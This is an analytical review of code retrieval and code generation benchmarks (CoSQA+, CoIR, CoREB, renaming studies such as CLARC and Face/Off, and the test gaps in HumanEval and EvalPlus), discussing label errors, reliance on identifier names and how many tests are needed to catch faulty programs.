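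The best system on CoSQA+ was a CodeBERT trained for code search, with an NDCG@10 (NDCG over the top ten results) of 0.232. A simple bag of words scored 0.037. Some of that gap may come from pooling, as in the CodeSearchNet Challenge, because the candidates came only from embedding models. CodeBERT was one of the three models used to select them, but the other two, UniXcoder and CodeT5+, scored 0.187 and 0.179, below several models that were not used in the selection.

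### How many of CoSQA's pairs are wrong?

Xue and colleagues quote *CoSQA+* as reporting that "around 51% of queries are paired with mismatching code" in the original CoSQA. The current version of *CoSQA+* does not contain this figure, and the tests it describes label newly formed pairs, not CoSQA's original ones. It is also unclear how much of the 51% reflects labeling errors. The count may include pairs that CoSQA itself marks as mismatches. It may also reflect a stricter standard, since *CoSQA+* requires a function to satisfy the query fully, while CoSQA accepts squared distance as an answer to "python measure distance between 2 points".

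Xue and colleagues provide better evidence by reading 80 pairs from CoSQA's test set themselves. They judged 37.5% clearly wrong, 22.5% weak and 40% reasonable. Because the sample is small, the combined 60% for wrong and weak pairs could be off by about 11 percentage points either way. But some of the errors are hard to dispute. "How to make seconds to time in python" is paired with `time2seconds`, which does the opposite conversion, and "python check file is readonly" is paired with a function that checks whether the user may read the file. A system that understood these functions would rank them low for these queries and get a lower score as a result.

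### CoIR and the case against it

CoIR, released in 2024, combines ten datasets under one scoring procedure and has become a common way to compare embedding models for code. In May 2026, Xue and colleagues published a critique of each dataset and a replacement for CoIR, called CoREB.

| Dataset in CoIR | What the system must find | Objection by Xue and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CodeSearchNet | The match between a function and its docstring | Shared words, old public data |
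| CodeSearchNet-CCR | The second part of a function, given the first | Cuts fall at random, even inside a name |
| CoSQA | A function for a Bing query | Many wrong pairs |
| APPS | A Python solution to a programming problem | No quality control |
| Synthetic Text2SQL | A database query for a question | Table and column names appear in both |
| StackOverflow QA | The answer to a question | About 0.15% of queries contain code |
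| CodeFeedback, single-turn | A reply to a request | A model wrote both, and some replies have no code |
| CodeFeedback, multi-turn | The last reply in a conversation | Earlier replies already contain the solution |
| CodeTransOcean (two datasets) | A matching program in another language | Only 180 to 446 test queries |

Xue and colleagues conclude that CodeSearchNet-CCR, StackOverflow QA and multi-turn CodeFeedback do not test code retrieval at all. This is convincing for multi-turn CodeFeedback, where a system can match the final reply to nearly identical code earlier in the query. StackOverflow QA is a reasonable test of finding programming advice, but a good score on it is weak evidence that a system can retrieve code.

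They also calculate that CodeSearchNet and datasets derived from it make up over 85% of CoIR's corpus. This raises the risk of contamination, because many code models were trained on CodeSearchNet. These datasets have less weight in a CoIR score than in the corpus. In a plain average over the ten datasets, CodeSearchNet and CodeSearchNet-CCR count for a fifth of the score, or three tenths with CoSQA, whose functions have the same origin.

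Every query in CoIR has exactly one right answer. Xue and colleagues argue that this makes NDCG and MRR "perfectly correlated", which is slightly too strong. Suppose system A ranks the right answer first for one query and misses it for another, while system B ranks it second for one and third for the other. A scores higher on MRR (0.50 to 0.42), but B scores higher on NDCG@10 (0.57 to 0.50). Still, when a benchmark accepts only one answer per query, both metrics count any other correct result as an error. Such results are common. Of the functions in CoSQA+ that answer at least one query, 36.7% answer two or more.

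### Building CoREB

CoREB runs programs to decide which are correct. Xue and colleagues took 342 problems dated September 2024 to April 2025 from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming contest problems. A language model changed the names and settings in each problem so that a system could not rely on recognizing the original, and people checked that the task was still the same. For example, one problem became a story about removing songs from a playlist while keeping a favorite sequence.

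Two language models, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then each wrote a solution to every problem in Python, Java, C++, Go and Ruby. Xue and colleagues ran each program on its problem's tests. Of the 3,414 programs, 1,065 passed every test. The rest stayed in the collection as hard negatives, which are wrong answers that look plausible.

The benchmark has three tasks. In text-to-code, the query is a full problem statement, a summary of 50 to 150 words or a short search phrase, and the system must find a program that solves the problem. In code-to-text, the system gets a program and must find its problem statement among altered versions with different requirements. In code-to-code, it gets a program and must find solutions to the same problem in other languages.

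Right answers have grade 2, hard negatives have grade 1, and everything else in the collection has no grade. Xue and colleagues set grade 1 to zero when computing NDCG, so ranking a failed solution first lowers the score exactly as much as ranking an unrelated program first. Grade 1 is useful in a separate analysis of how often wrong solutions outrank right ones.

### Results

These are NDCG@10 scores for six of the eleven embedding models on the newer of CoREB's two releases, which has 175 problems. The number before "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

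| Model | Text-to-code, full statement | Text-to-code, short query | Code-to-text | Code-to-code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Embedding 2 | 0.565 | 0.000 | 0.813 | 0.698 | 0.637 |
| C2LLM-7B | 0.578 | 0.004 | 0.795 | 0.659 | 0.629 |
| Jina-code-0.5B | 0.514 | 0.003 | 0.755 | 0.677 | 0.588 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.504 | 0.015 | 0.728 | 0.392 | 0.546 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.381 | 0.005 | 0.660 | 0.320 | 0.481 |
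| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.460 | 0.008 | 0.617 | 0.384 | 0.477 |

The models' scores vary most on the code-to-code task, from 0.320 to 0.698. Jina-code-0.5B, a small model trained on code, scored more than twice as high on it as Qwen3-8B, a general model 16 times its size. Xue and colleagues attribute the gap to training on matching programs in different languages.

Gemini Embedding 2's overall lead is small, and on the older release C2LLM-7B came first with 0.639, ahead of Gemini Embedding 2 at 0.607.

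The analysis of hard negatives gives the most direct evidence on whether these models represent what a program does. For queries where a right answer and a hard negative both reached the top ten, Xue and colleagues counted how often a hard negative ranked above the best right answer. In text-to-code this happened more than 55% of the time for every model, and 64% of the time for Gemini Embedding 2. The labels for this task contain 3,136 hard negatives and 2,814 right answers, so random shuffling would rank a hard negative first a little over half the time. By this rough comparison, the models can find programs written for a problem but cannot tell which of them work.

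However, some hard negatives are not really wrong. When a problem has too few failed programs, Xue and colleagues add correct ones, such as programs in a language the query did not ask for. Their prompt also told the models to call `main()` at the bottom of every file, which is normal in Python but stops a C++, Java or Go program from compiling. The sample failed program in their appendix is in C++ and ends with this call, so it would have failed even with a correct algorithm. This problem cannot affect every program, since nearly a third of the C++ solutions passed.

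### Why short queries score zero

Xue and colleagues call short queries the "single largest unsolved gap" in code search. They argue that a phrase of about 19 tokens gives an embedding model too little context, and suggest having a language model expand the query first.

Vague queries can't explain scores this low. Ranking the 1,744 programs in random order would give an NDCG@10 of about 0.003, and the eleven models scored between 0.000 and 0.015. Suppose a query fits 100 programs equally well, but only two of them count as right. A model that ranked those 100 first, in random order, would score about 0.06 on average, several times higher than any of the eleven did.

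Vague queries don't explain the low scores well, because some queries are specific. One asks for "the Kth character after repeatedly inverting case and concatenating a string 10^100 times". Few contest problems fit that description, and a model that can find solutions from a 100-word summary should get at least some queries like this right. Lack of understanding doesn't explain the scores well either, since a model should beat chance by matching words alone.

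A fault in the labels or the scoring is therefore a serious possibility. The paper's appendix still contains traces of an earlier labeling scheme. It states that all solutions to a problem count as relevant in text-to-code, which contradicts the main text, and its sample labels give right answers grade 1, which does not count in the final scoring. If most of the short queries had kept such labels, their scores would be close to zero. This explanation is only a guess, because the samples for longer queries have the same old grades, yet those queries score normally. Inspecting the top results for a few dozen short queries could settle the question.

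The doubt also applies to the ranking of tasks. Xue and colleagues rank text-to-code as the hardest, with an average of 0.39 across models, against 0.52 for code-to-code. Without the short queries, the text-to-code average rises to 0.51.

### Contest programs and shared names

CoSQA's queries, which people typed into Bing, average fewer than seven words and mostly ask for something small, such as how to check whether a variable is a string. A full problem statement in CoREB averages 431 tokens, and its answer is a complete contest program. Gong and colleagues surveyed 200 programmers, most with under five years' experience, about when they need several code examples. The two most common answers were learning how to use an API (the set of functions a library offers), at 70.5%, and finding ways to implement an algorithm, at 66.5%. CoREB covers part of the need for algorithms but does not cover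 learning an API. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that their queries come from a language model and that contest code may not represent company or library code.

Word matching could also work on CoREB. The playlist problem names its inputs `playlist`, `favoriteSequence` and `removableIndices`, and the sample C++ solution uses the same names. Solutions in other languages are likely to share them, because the prompt includes any starter code that comes with the problem, with an instruction not to change it. A system could then match a program to its problem, or to its translation in another language, by names alone. Xue and colleagues criticize Synthetic Text2SQL for this weakness, noting that keyword search scores highly on it, but they report no keyword search result for CoREB. Running a keyword search, or renaming the variables in the solutions, would show how much of the 0.698 score on code-to-code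 search depends on shared names.

### The reranker and the choice of models

Xue and colleagues also present their own reranker, CoREB-Reranker. A reranker is a slower model that reads the query together with each of the top search results, then reorders those results. They tested CoREB-Reranker and four existing rerankers on the results of C2LLM-7B, and only CoREB-Reranker improved all three tasks.

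The comparison favors Xue and colleagues' reranker because they trained it partly on CoREB's older release, which has different problems but the same format and solutions written by the same two models. The existing rerankers had no such training. Qwen3-Reranker-4B, the model they started from, came close without it, gaining 3.3% on code-to-code and losing 0.1% on text-to-code and 3.2% on code-to-text. Their training data also included CoSQA, although they object to its labels.

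Four of the paper's seven authors also worked on C2LLM and three on F2LLM, two model families that supply five of the eleven embedding models in the comparison. The paper advises choosing embeddings specialized for code and singles out the two C2LLM models as the best open ones for their size. This doesn't make the scores wrong, and a Google model has the best overall result in the main table. But the people claiming that code search lacks a good reranker are releasing one, and an independent test on real developer queries would be stronger evidence.

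### How coding agents find code

Xue and colleagues justify CoREB partly by its use for coding agents. They say SWE-agent, OpenHands and Cursor rely on embedding search followed by reranking, but they report no experiment with an agent. The description does not fit SWE-agent as released in 2024, which let its model search for file names and exact strings of text. Cursor, a commercial code editor, has used an embedding index of the user's repository.

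An agent that uses text search has to guess a string that occurs in the right file, such as an error message or a function name. If the guess fails, it can read some of the code and try another string. CoREB scores a single ranked list for a fixed query, and Xue and colleagues list interactive search among its omissions. Its scores therefore provide almost no evidence of how well such an agent finds code.

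The benchmark covers search, which is one step of the work for an agent that uses embeddings. The order of the results matters less to an agent than to a person, because the agent can read all of the top ten and run the promising ones. So Recall@10, the share of right answers that reach the top ten, is more informative here than NDCG, which also depends on their order. On text-to-code, C2LLM-7B has a Recall@10 of 0.753 but an NDCG@10 of only 0.443. An agent with tests to run could also discard many of the failed solutions that embedding models rank too high.

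## Renaming experiments: what models do when names are removed or misleading

Researchers have run renaming experiments on code benchmarks for several years, though Xue and colleagues did not test CoREB with renamed variables. In these experiments, researchers take functions with known answers, change the identifiers without changing the behavior, and compare a model's scores on the two versions.

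The function below, for example, counts the vowels in a word. The second version has neutral names, and the third has names that would suit a different task, adding up the prices in a shopping basket.

```python
# Original names
def count_vowels(word):
    vowels = 0
    for letter in word:
        if letter in "aeiou":
            vowels += 1
    return vowels

# Neutral names
def func(arg0):
    arg1 = 0
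    for arg2 in arg0:
        if arg2 in "aeiou":
            arg1 += 1
    return arg1

# Misleading names
def total_price(basket):
    total = 0
    for price in basket:
        if price in "aeiou":
            total += 1
    return total
```

All three versions return the same result for the same input. The text `"aeiou"` stays because changing it would change what the function does, so even the neutral version contains a strong clue that lets a programmer work out its purpose. Neutral names test how well a model manages without the programmer's words, while misleading names test whether it follows names that the code contradicts.

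### Two early experiments

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *CodeXGLUE*, made AdvTest, a code search test with neutral names, from the Python part of CodeSearchNet. They first tried renaming on the ordinary CodeSearchNet test, where CodeBERT's MRR fell from 0.869 to 0.507 and RoBERTa's from 0.809 to 0.419. AdvTest is harder still, because a model must find each query's function among all 19,210 test functions instead of 1,000. CodeBERT scored only 0.272 on it, but that score reflects both the renaming and the larger collection, so the earlier comparison is better evidence about names.

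The fall has two likely causes. Renaming removes the words that a docstring shares with its function's names. The models had also trained on functions with ordinary names, so code full of `arg0` and `arg1` was unfamiliar. AdvTest keeps ordinary names in its training functions, so its results cannot separate the two causes.

In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) tested text-generating models by putting a line such as `len, print = print, len` above a Python function. This line swaps two built-in functions, so `print(x)` returns the length of `x` and `len(x)` displays `x`. The correct way to display the length of `x` therefore changes from `print(len(x))` to `len(print(x))`, and a model that still writes the usual version has ignored the swap.

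The experiment used 1,000 functions from GitHub, each with two possible bodies. One was the original body, now wrong because two names had been swapped, and the other exchanged those names to match the swap. Every model in the main experiment, including the GPT-3 family and Meta's OPT family, gave the wrong body a higher probability. In those two families, the larger models favored it more strongly. Chat models did slightly better when asked to choose between the two versions. Anthropic's early Claude models chose correctly 10–18% of the time, and GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 less than 4%. Guessing would give 50%, so the usual meaning of the names was leading these models to the wrong answer.

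The test is harsh because the wrong body is the code that a programmer published. A model may have seen that exact text in training, which would raise the probability it assigns to the text regardless of the first line. The experiment shows that text generators from 2023 and earlier could not depart from a strongly learned pattern when the code required it, but it provides no information about current models.

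### Masking names in code search

*SACL* (Gupta, Lakshmy and Xie, 2025) tests code search on HumanEval, the hand-written problem set of Chen and colleagues, and MBPP, another set of short Python problems. The search system gets a problem statement as the query and has to find the solution. Recall@1 is the share of queries for which the system ranks the right function first.

On MBPP, the embedding model GIST-large had a Recall@1 of 98.6% with the original code. Removing docstrings and comments cut this to 62.4%, replacing function names as well cut it to 22.0%, and replacing variable names too cut it to 9.0%, so names account for only part of the fall. On HumanEval, removing the docstrings made almost no difference, because the queries contain the exact first line of the target function. Replacing function names then reduced Recall@1 to 54.3%, and replacing variable names too reduced it to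 18.9%. The near-perfect scores on the original code came largely from text that the query and the answer had in common.

Gupta and colleagues then masked only the right answer and left the names and docstrings of the other functions in place. On HumanEval, the average rank of the right answer worsened from 87, when every function was masked, to 288. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, it worsened from 26 to 97. Both models therefore ranked many irrelevant functions above the right one because those functions were better documented. In a real repository, where only some code has good names and comments, a search tool built on these models could consistently miss the poorly documented code.

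The two models depend most on different kinds of names. With docstrings removed from every function, masking function names moved GIST-large's average rank to 8, while masking variable names moved it only to 1.35. For OpenAI's model, variable names mattered slightly more than function names, and much more when the other functions were left unmasked. A benchmark that renames only functions, or only variables, could therefore rank the two models differently.

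### CLARC: real C and C++ functions

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *CLARC*, ran a larger version of the experiment on 1,245 C and C++ functions from 45 popular GitHub repositories. Their benchmark, released in March 2026, sorts the functions by how much they depend on other code in the project:

- The 526 functions in Group 1 use only the standard library.
- The 469 in Group 2 also use types defined by the project, such as a structure holding a customer record.
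- The 250 in Group 3 call other functions from the project, known as helpers.

Language models wrote the queries and were instructed to describe each function's purpose without using its identifiers. Doctoral students compared these descriptions with ones by experienced engineers for a sample of 125 functions per group, without knowing which were which. They rated the models' descriptions at least as highly as the engineers'.

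Wang and colleagues then changed the code in several ways. The neutral version uses names such as `func_a` and `class_d`, which still show whether something is a function or a type. The random version removes that hint too. They also compiled the functions into x86 assembly, the basic instructions a processor carries out, and into WebAssembly, a similar low-level format for web browsers. The scores are NDCG multiplied by 100 for two commercial embedding models. The Group 3 functions include the code of their helpers.

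| Functions | Model | Original names | Neutral names | Random names | Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Voyage-code-3 | 89.0 | 87.6 | 83.9 | 34.1 |
| Group 1 | OpenAI | 83.6 | 74.8 | 66.6 | 11.5 |
| Group 2 | Voyage-code-3 | 94.1 | 81.1 | 75.2 | 35.3 |
| Group 2 | OpenAI | 85.9 | 44.2 | 32.5 | 6.9 |
| Group 3 | Voyage-code-3 | 89.1 | 63.9 | 66.4 | 18.8 |
| Group 3 | OpenAI | 83.8 | 34.8 | 33.3 | 4.8 |

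Wang and colleagues conclude that code search models rely heavily on words instead of what the code does. The scores for Group 2 and Group 3 fit this conclusion, but Group 1 is an exception. In that group, Voyage-code-3 and two open models, Nomic-emb-code and OASIS, each lost less than two points with neutral names. When a function contains everything needed to work out what it does, the best of these models can usually find it without the programmer's names.

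The Group 2 results are harder to interpret because the language models that wrote the queries saw the definitions of the project's own types, and the search models probably did not. The average Group 2 function is only slightly longer than the average Group 1 function (138 tokens against 119), which suggests that the definitions were not included. If a type called `Invoice` becomes `class_d` and is defined elsewhere, nothing in the function may show that it deals with invoices. A programmer given the same text would have the same difficulty, so part of the fall in Group 2 is due to missing information. The difference between the two search models is better evidence of a weakness, because both worked from the same text and OpenAI's model lost more than three times as much as Voyage-code-3 with neutral names.

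CLARC also shows that embedding models that rely on names do more than count shared words. BM25, a standard keyword method, scored only 10.5 in Group 1 and 17.8 in Group 2 with the original names, because the queries avoid those names. The four strongest embedding models scored between 84 and 94. They evidently connect related words, for example by matching a query about deleting an entry to a function called `removeItem`. This is more useful than keyword matching, but it still depends on the programmer having chosen good names.

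The assembly scores are much lower, but compilation changes far more than the names. Compilation lengthens the average Group 1 function from 119 tokens to 754 and translates it into a language that appears much less often in public code. These scores show that two embedding models handle assembly badly, but not how much of the drop comes from the missing names.

Training on renamed code should solve the problem if its main cause is unfamiliar names. Wang and colleagues tried this with two models and 5,472 training pairs. In Group 1, training on neutral names raised the MRR (again multiplied by 100) of the small model CodeT5+ from 58.8 to 74.5 on code with original names and from 40.2 to 72.7 on code with neutral names, which almost closed the gap. In Group 2 the same training left a gap of 22 points, and random names still caused large falls in both groups. OASIS, which was already good at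 the task, mostly got worse. Fine-tuning therefore did not close the gap in general, but the CodeT5+ result suggests that unfamiliar style can explain a good part of the fall for simple functions.

### Misleading names

Face/Off, the renaming test that Shen and colleagues published in September 2026, evaluates both search models and models that generate text. Its misleading names come from another real function, called the donor. In one task, the model gets a piece of code and two descriptions, one of that code and one of the donor, and has to choose the one that matches the code. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

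| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8 | 81.4 | 52.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6 | 98.6 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0 | 98.6 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.0 | 99.0 | 76.1 |

Three of the four models did as well, or nearly as well, with placeholders such as `func0` and `var1` as they had before renaming. Their wrong answers in the last column therefore come from what the borrowed names suggest, rather than from the loss of the original names. A model that went by the names alone would nearly always choose the donor's description, but these three chose correctly about three quarters of the time, so they usually relied more on the code than on the names.

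In a related task, the models saw only one description and had to judge whether it fitted the code. Replacing names with placeholders cut GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 88.3% to 79.7%. In almost all the new errors, it rejected a correct description. The model had apparently become less likely to answer yes, even though it could still pick the right description out of two. A fall in a yes-or-no score after renaming may therefore reflect a stronger tendency to answer no as well as worse comprehension.

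The embedding model in the study, OpenAI's text-embedding-3, did worse. Its MRR, multiplied by 100, fell from 91.5 with original names to 72.2 with placeholders and 47.2 with misleading names.

Shen and colleagues also had the four text generators finish partly written HumanEval functions without the problem description. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 86.2% with original names, 89.4% with placeholders and 57.5% with misleading names. In one example, a function that should compute the mean absolute deviation of a list was named `even_odd_count`, and GPT-3.5-turbo wrote code that counted even and odd numbers. A person might well have followed the name too, because without a description it is one of the few indications of what the programmer wants. Some of the high scores may also come from memory, because HumanEval's solutions have been public since 2021.

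To remove much of this ambiguity, Shen and colleagues also ran an experiment on 317 variables whose type, such as text or whole number, was clear from the surrounding code. They renamed only those variables and asked three text generators to identify each one's type. Renaming changed accuracy by at most 3.2 percentage points, sometimes upward, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Misleading names therefore had little effect on these models when the surrounding code made the type clear.

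The newest models in Face/Off date from mid-2024, which is old by the standards of late 2026, and CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT date from 2020. Shen and colleagues tried to reduce the effect of renaming by warning the text generators that names might be wrong, and by training smaller models on code with placeholders. Both helped, but scores on code with misleading names stayed below those on the original code. It is not known whether the strongest current models would need such help.

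### Information that only the names carry

*When Names Disappear* shows how much names can help a model summarize a program. GPT-4o graded the summaries, including its own, partly on how well they captured the program's purpose. When names were removed, the average score of its own summaries of whole classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7. In one case, GPT-4o recognized a Minesweeper game from the original code but described only updates to a grid when the names were gone. The average score of its summaries of programming contest solutions fell only from 73.4 to 70.1. Variable names in the contest code have a median length of about two characters, so removing them took away little information, and the algorithm itself usually reveals the task.

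The reverse task, restoring names from the code, shows how much information is lost when names are removed. In *More Context, Mixed Results*, Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues (2026) gave three language models Java code from 51 projects in which a tool had replaced the names with meaningless ones. Even in the best setup, the models recovered only 16.4% of the names exactly. Exact matching is strict, since it counts `getResource` as wrong when the original was `getURL`. Still, a programmer's choice of name often depends on facts about the project that no single function contains.

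People use names too. Shen and colleagues cite studies in which descriptive names helped programmers find faults faster and misleading cues gave them a false first impression. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) draws on an earlier study in which 50 computer science students predicted what short functions return. They were right 40.5% of the time with original names and 38.0% with misleading ones. Beginners' accuracy fell from 34.2% to 26.3%. The most experienced group did better with misleading names, but the group was small and the difference may be chance. It would be unreasonable to expect a model to ignore names altogether, but people's use of names doesn't explain a fall of 40 points, like the one in OpenAI's Group 2 scores.

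One possible explanation is that an embedding model has to compute a function's vector before anyone has typed a query. The vector has to be useful for any later question about the function, and details that do not fit are lost. The training pairs, often from CodeSearchNet, also reward the model for encoding names. These models are also usually small, because they have to process very large collections without using much compute. The open models in CLARC range from 110 million to 7 billion parameters.

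Part of the *SACL* experiment supports this explanation. Gupta and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B, a small text generator, describe each masked function in words, and then ranked the results by both the code and the description. With all names and docstrings masked, GIST-large's Recall@1 rose from 9.0% to 18.4% on MBPP and from 18.9% to 31.7% on HumanEval. The masked code evidently still contained information that the text generator could use but the original vector did not capture. However, the single vector is only part of the problem, because the scores remained low and GPT-4o also did worse on masked code when it read the query together with the 50 best results and chose among them.

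### Larger models and familiar algorithms

Neumüller, Boll and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness*, asked larger text generators whether a given Java method from a real open-source project implements a particular algorithm, such as bubble sort or binary search. The main test set had more than 70,000 methods, most of which implemented none of the seven algorithms tested. The researchers then replaced the identifiers with random names and repeated the test. Recall is the share of real implementations that a model finds, and precision is the share of its positive answers that are right.

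| Model | Recall, original names | Recall, random names | Precision, original names | Precision, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.76 |

Without the names, GPT-4o mini lost 4 points of recall and Mixtral lost 5. Neumüller and colleagues write that all three models lost recall, but in their own results Llama gained 4 points. Precision rose for every model, and all three did better on a measure that combines precision and recall. Neumüller and colleagues suggest that the original names had caused false alarms, for example when a method called `sort` used an algorithm other than bubble sort.

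The names were still informative, since the researchers' simple keyword filter kept 96% of the real implementations while discarding 72% of all methods. The models could use this information but mostly did not need it. This is good evidence that text generators of this size recognize well-known algorithms from the code itself. The evidence does not extend to search models, or to code whose purpose depends on a particular business or project. Bubble sort has a distinctive structure that appears in many textbooks, and answering a yes-or-no question about it is much easier than finding one function among thousands.

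The best evidence for a more recent model is a small case study, *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026). Guzmán Lorenzo gave Claude Opus 4.6 JavaScript programs with deliberately wrong names, such as `attraction` for a force that pushes objects apart. When the code was readable, the model corrected the wrong names in every test. Guzmán Lorenzo then scrambled the programs with a tool that hides their structure and asked the model to restore them. The model recovered the wrong names and kept them in its code, but in 15 of 17 such runs on a physics simulation, its comments described the real operation correctly.

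A wrong name in a model's output therefore does not prove that the model misread the code. Restoring a program can reasonably mean restoring the names it had, good or bad. When Guzmán Lorenzo asked for a fresh implementation instead, most of the wrong names disappeared. The study covers only two programs, and its author graded the comments knowing which names were wrong. But it suggests that a model may identify an operation correctly and still use a name that contradicts it, which a single accuracy score cannot capture.

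### Rebuilding games from compiled programs

Compiled video games are a much harder case than any of the renamed functions. A finished game usually contains processor instructions without the programmers' names or comments. For years, volunteers have decompiled games, working backward from these instructions to source code that people can read and adapt. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, reported for 404 Media in October 2026 that AI now easily does this work, which had historically been "brutally difficult". The change disrupted the hobby. According to Kicevski (2026), in *decomp.dev Disables Its Public Index as AI-Assisted Ports Strain the Community*, a website that tracks such projects stopped accepting new ones and took down its public list, but continued to track existing ones.

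This task gives a model more chances to correct its mistakes than CLARC, where the best embedding model scored between 19 and 35 on assembly. An embedding model reads each function only once, but a coding agent can write a possible version of the source code, test it, look at the differences and try again. The test can be automatic because the agent has the original program to compare with. In one common method, the agent compiles its source code with the compiler that the game's developers used and compares the instructions. If they are identical, the new code does what the old code did.

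The check makes the result reliable but weaker as evidence about the model, because an agent may succeed either by working out what the instructions do or by trying many small changes until the differences disappear. Neither news report is a controlled experiment, and readers can't tell from a finished project how many attempts failed. The success does show that missing names are no longer a barrier for current agents that can test their work. It is little evidence of what the same models would conclude from reading the instructions once, and the check does not test whether the names they give to the recovered functions are right.

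## HumanEval, APPS and CodeContests: programs graded by tests

HumanEval, APPS and CodeContests, released in 2021 and 2022, are well-known benchmarks in which a model writes programs from descriptions. Graders run each program on a limited set of tests, so the score depends on how many wrong programs those tests accept. Researchers have found serious gaps in the tests of all three benchmarks.

### From comparing text to running programs

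Before these benchmarks, researchers mostly graded generated code by its resemblance to a reference solution, often with BLEU, a measure from machine translation. BLEU counts the short runs of words a text shares with the reference. Like any text comparison, it gives lower scores to correct programs that are written differently from the reference.

Chen and colleagues calculated BLEU for programs written by Codex, the OpenAI model they introduced with HumanEval. On four randomly chosen problems, the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) found in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* that BLEU can also rank models in the wrong order. On problems of medium difficulty, the smallest GPT-2 model scored slightly higher on BLEU than GPT-Neo (29.7 to 29.1), although GPT-Neo solved more of them. GPT-Neo's BLEU score also rose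 from the easiest problems to the hardest, while the share of problems it solved fell from 3.9% to zero.

### HumanEval

HumanEval has 164 Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. One problem asks for the sum of the odd numbers at even positions in a list. Python counts positions from 0, so in `[5, 8, 7, 1]` the numbers at even positions are 5 and 7, and the answer is 12. The model has to distinguish a condition on the number from a condition on its position. The largest Codex model got this right in 17% of its attempts. It succeeded 90% of the time when it only had to add 1 to every number in a list, and 0.5% of the time when it had to undo a simple cipher that rearranges letters in groups of three.

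In 2021, Codex solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems with one attempt at each, and GPT-3 solved none. For 70.2% of the problems, at least one of 100 attempts by Codex passed the tests. In 2023, GPT-4 solved 88.4% with one attempt at each.

Chen and colleagues also tested understanding more directly. They wrote 13 simple instructions for editing text, such as "convert the string to lowercase", and joined several into one task. Each added instruction cut Codex's success rate by a factor of two to three. They point out that a programmer who can carry out two such steps in a row should be able to carry out any number. In another task, Codex had to add 3 to one number, subtract 4 from two others, and multiply all four numbers together. It left out one of the subtractions and multiplied only two of the numbers. Codex could evidently write many short functions without reliably following how the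 parts of a description fit together.

### EvalPlus: more tests for the same problems

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a HumanEval problem in which a function must return the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT wrote a function that sorted the common elements but then turned them into a set, a Python structure that does not keep its elements in order. Sets of small numbers often come out in ascending order anyway, so the function passed every HumanEval test. It failed when both lists were `[6, 8, 1]`.

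To find such errors, Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus, which generates new tests in several steps:

1. ChatGPT reads the reference solution and some existing tests, and writes about 30 new inputs designed to cause trouble.
2. A program makes many small changes to these inputs, for example by adding 1 to a number or by removing or repeating an item in a list.
3. Conditions that Liu and colleagues wrote by hand for 83 of the problems remove inputs that the task does not allow.
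4. The reference solution and the model's program both run on each remaining input, and the model's program fails if their results differ.

This raised the average number of tests per problem from 9.6 to 764. (The 9.6 is higher than Chen and colleagues' average because Liu and colleagues include four problems with over 100 random checks each.) The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved in one attempt.

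| Model | Original tests | EvalPlus tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4 | 76.2 |
| ChatGPT | 73.2 | 63.4 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2 | 64.6 |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3 | 67.1 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 51.8 | 42.7 |
| StarCoder | 34.1 | 29.3 |

GPT-4 went from 145 solved problems to 125, so about one in seven of its accepted programs was wrong.

Liu and colleagues stress that the new tests also changed the ranking, because the two open models based on CodeLlama overtook ChatGPT. The evidence for this is weak. WizardCoder leads by only two problems, and the table covers only one program per problem, which each model wrote by choosing the most likely next token at every step. When Liu and colleagues averaged over many random samples instead, Phind-CodeLlama was already ahead of ChatGPT on the original tests, and WizardCoder was behind ChatGPT on both sets. The fall in scores is much better established,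 since it appeared in almost all 26 models.

Liu and colleagues also found faults in 18 of HumanEval's own reference solutions, or 11% of them. Ten had faulty logic, five failed on unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were too slow. One function was supposed to check whether a date is valid. For the short months, it rejected a date under this condition:

`month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30`

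Python evaluates `and` before `or`, so the condition holds for any day above 30 in any month. The function therefore rejected 31 December 1999, and none of the original tests revealed the mistake. Liu and colleagues had to rewrite the reference solutions before generating tests, or a correct program would have failed for accepting that date.

MBPP, from 2021, has 974 problems written by crowd workers and only three tests for each, so a program with the same kind of error can easily pass.

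### How many tests are enough?

Suppose a program gives the wrong result on 5% of all inputs, and a grader picks test inputs at random. Each test has a 95% chance of missing the error, so the program passes n independent tests with probability 0.95ⁿ. That probability is 86% with 3 tests, as in MBPP, 66% with 8 tests, about as many as HumanEval has, and 1.7% with 80 tests.

Rarer errors are much harder to find, so adding more tests doesn't completely solve the problem. A program that is wrong on one input in a thousand has a 99% chance of passing 8 random tests and a 47% chance of passing 764.

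Real errors also tend to occur together in special cases, such as an empty list, a negative number or the last day of a month, rather than evenly across the inputs. The faulty date function is wrong on seven days of the year, including 31 December, so a single test on that date always exposes the error. If the tests were randomly chosen valid dates, the function would pass all 8 of 8 tests 86% of the time and all 80 of 80 tests 21% of the time. If they were random strings of characters, hardly any would be dates, and millions of tests might miss the error.

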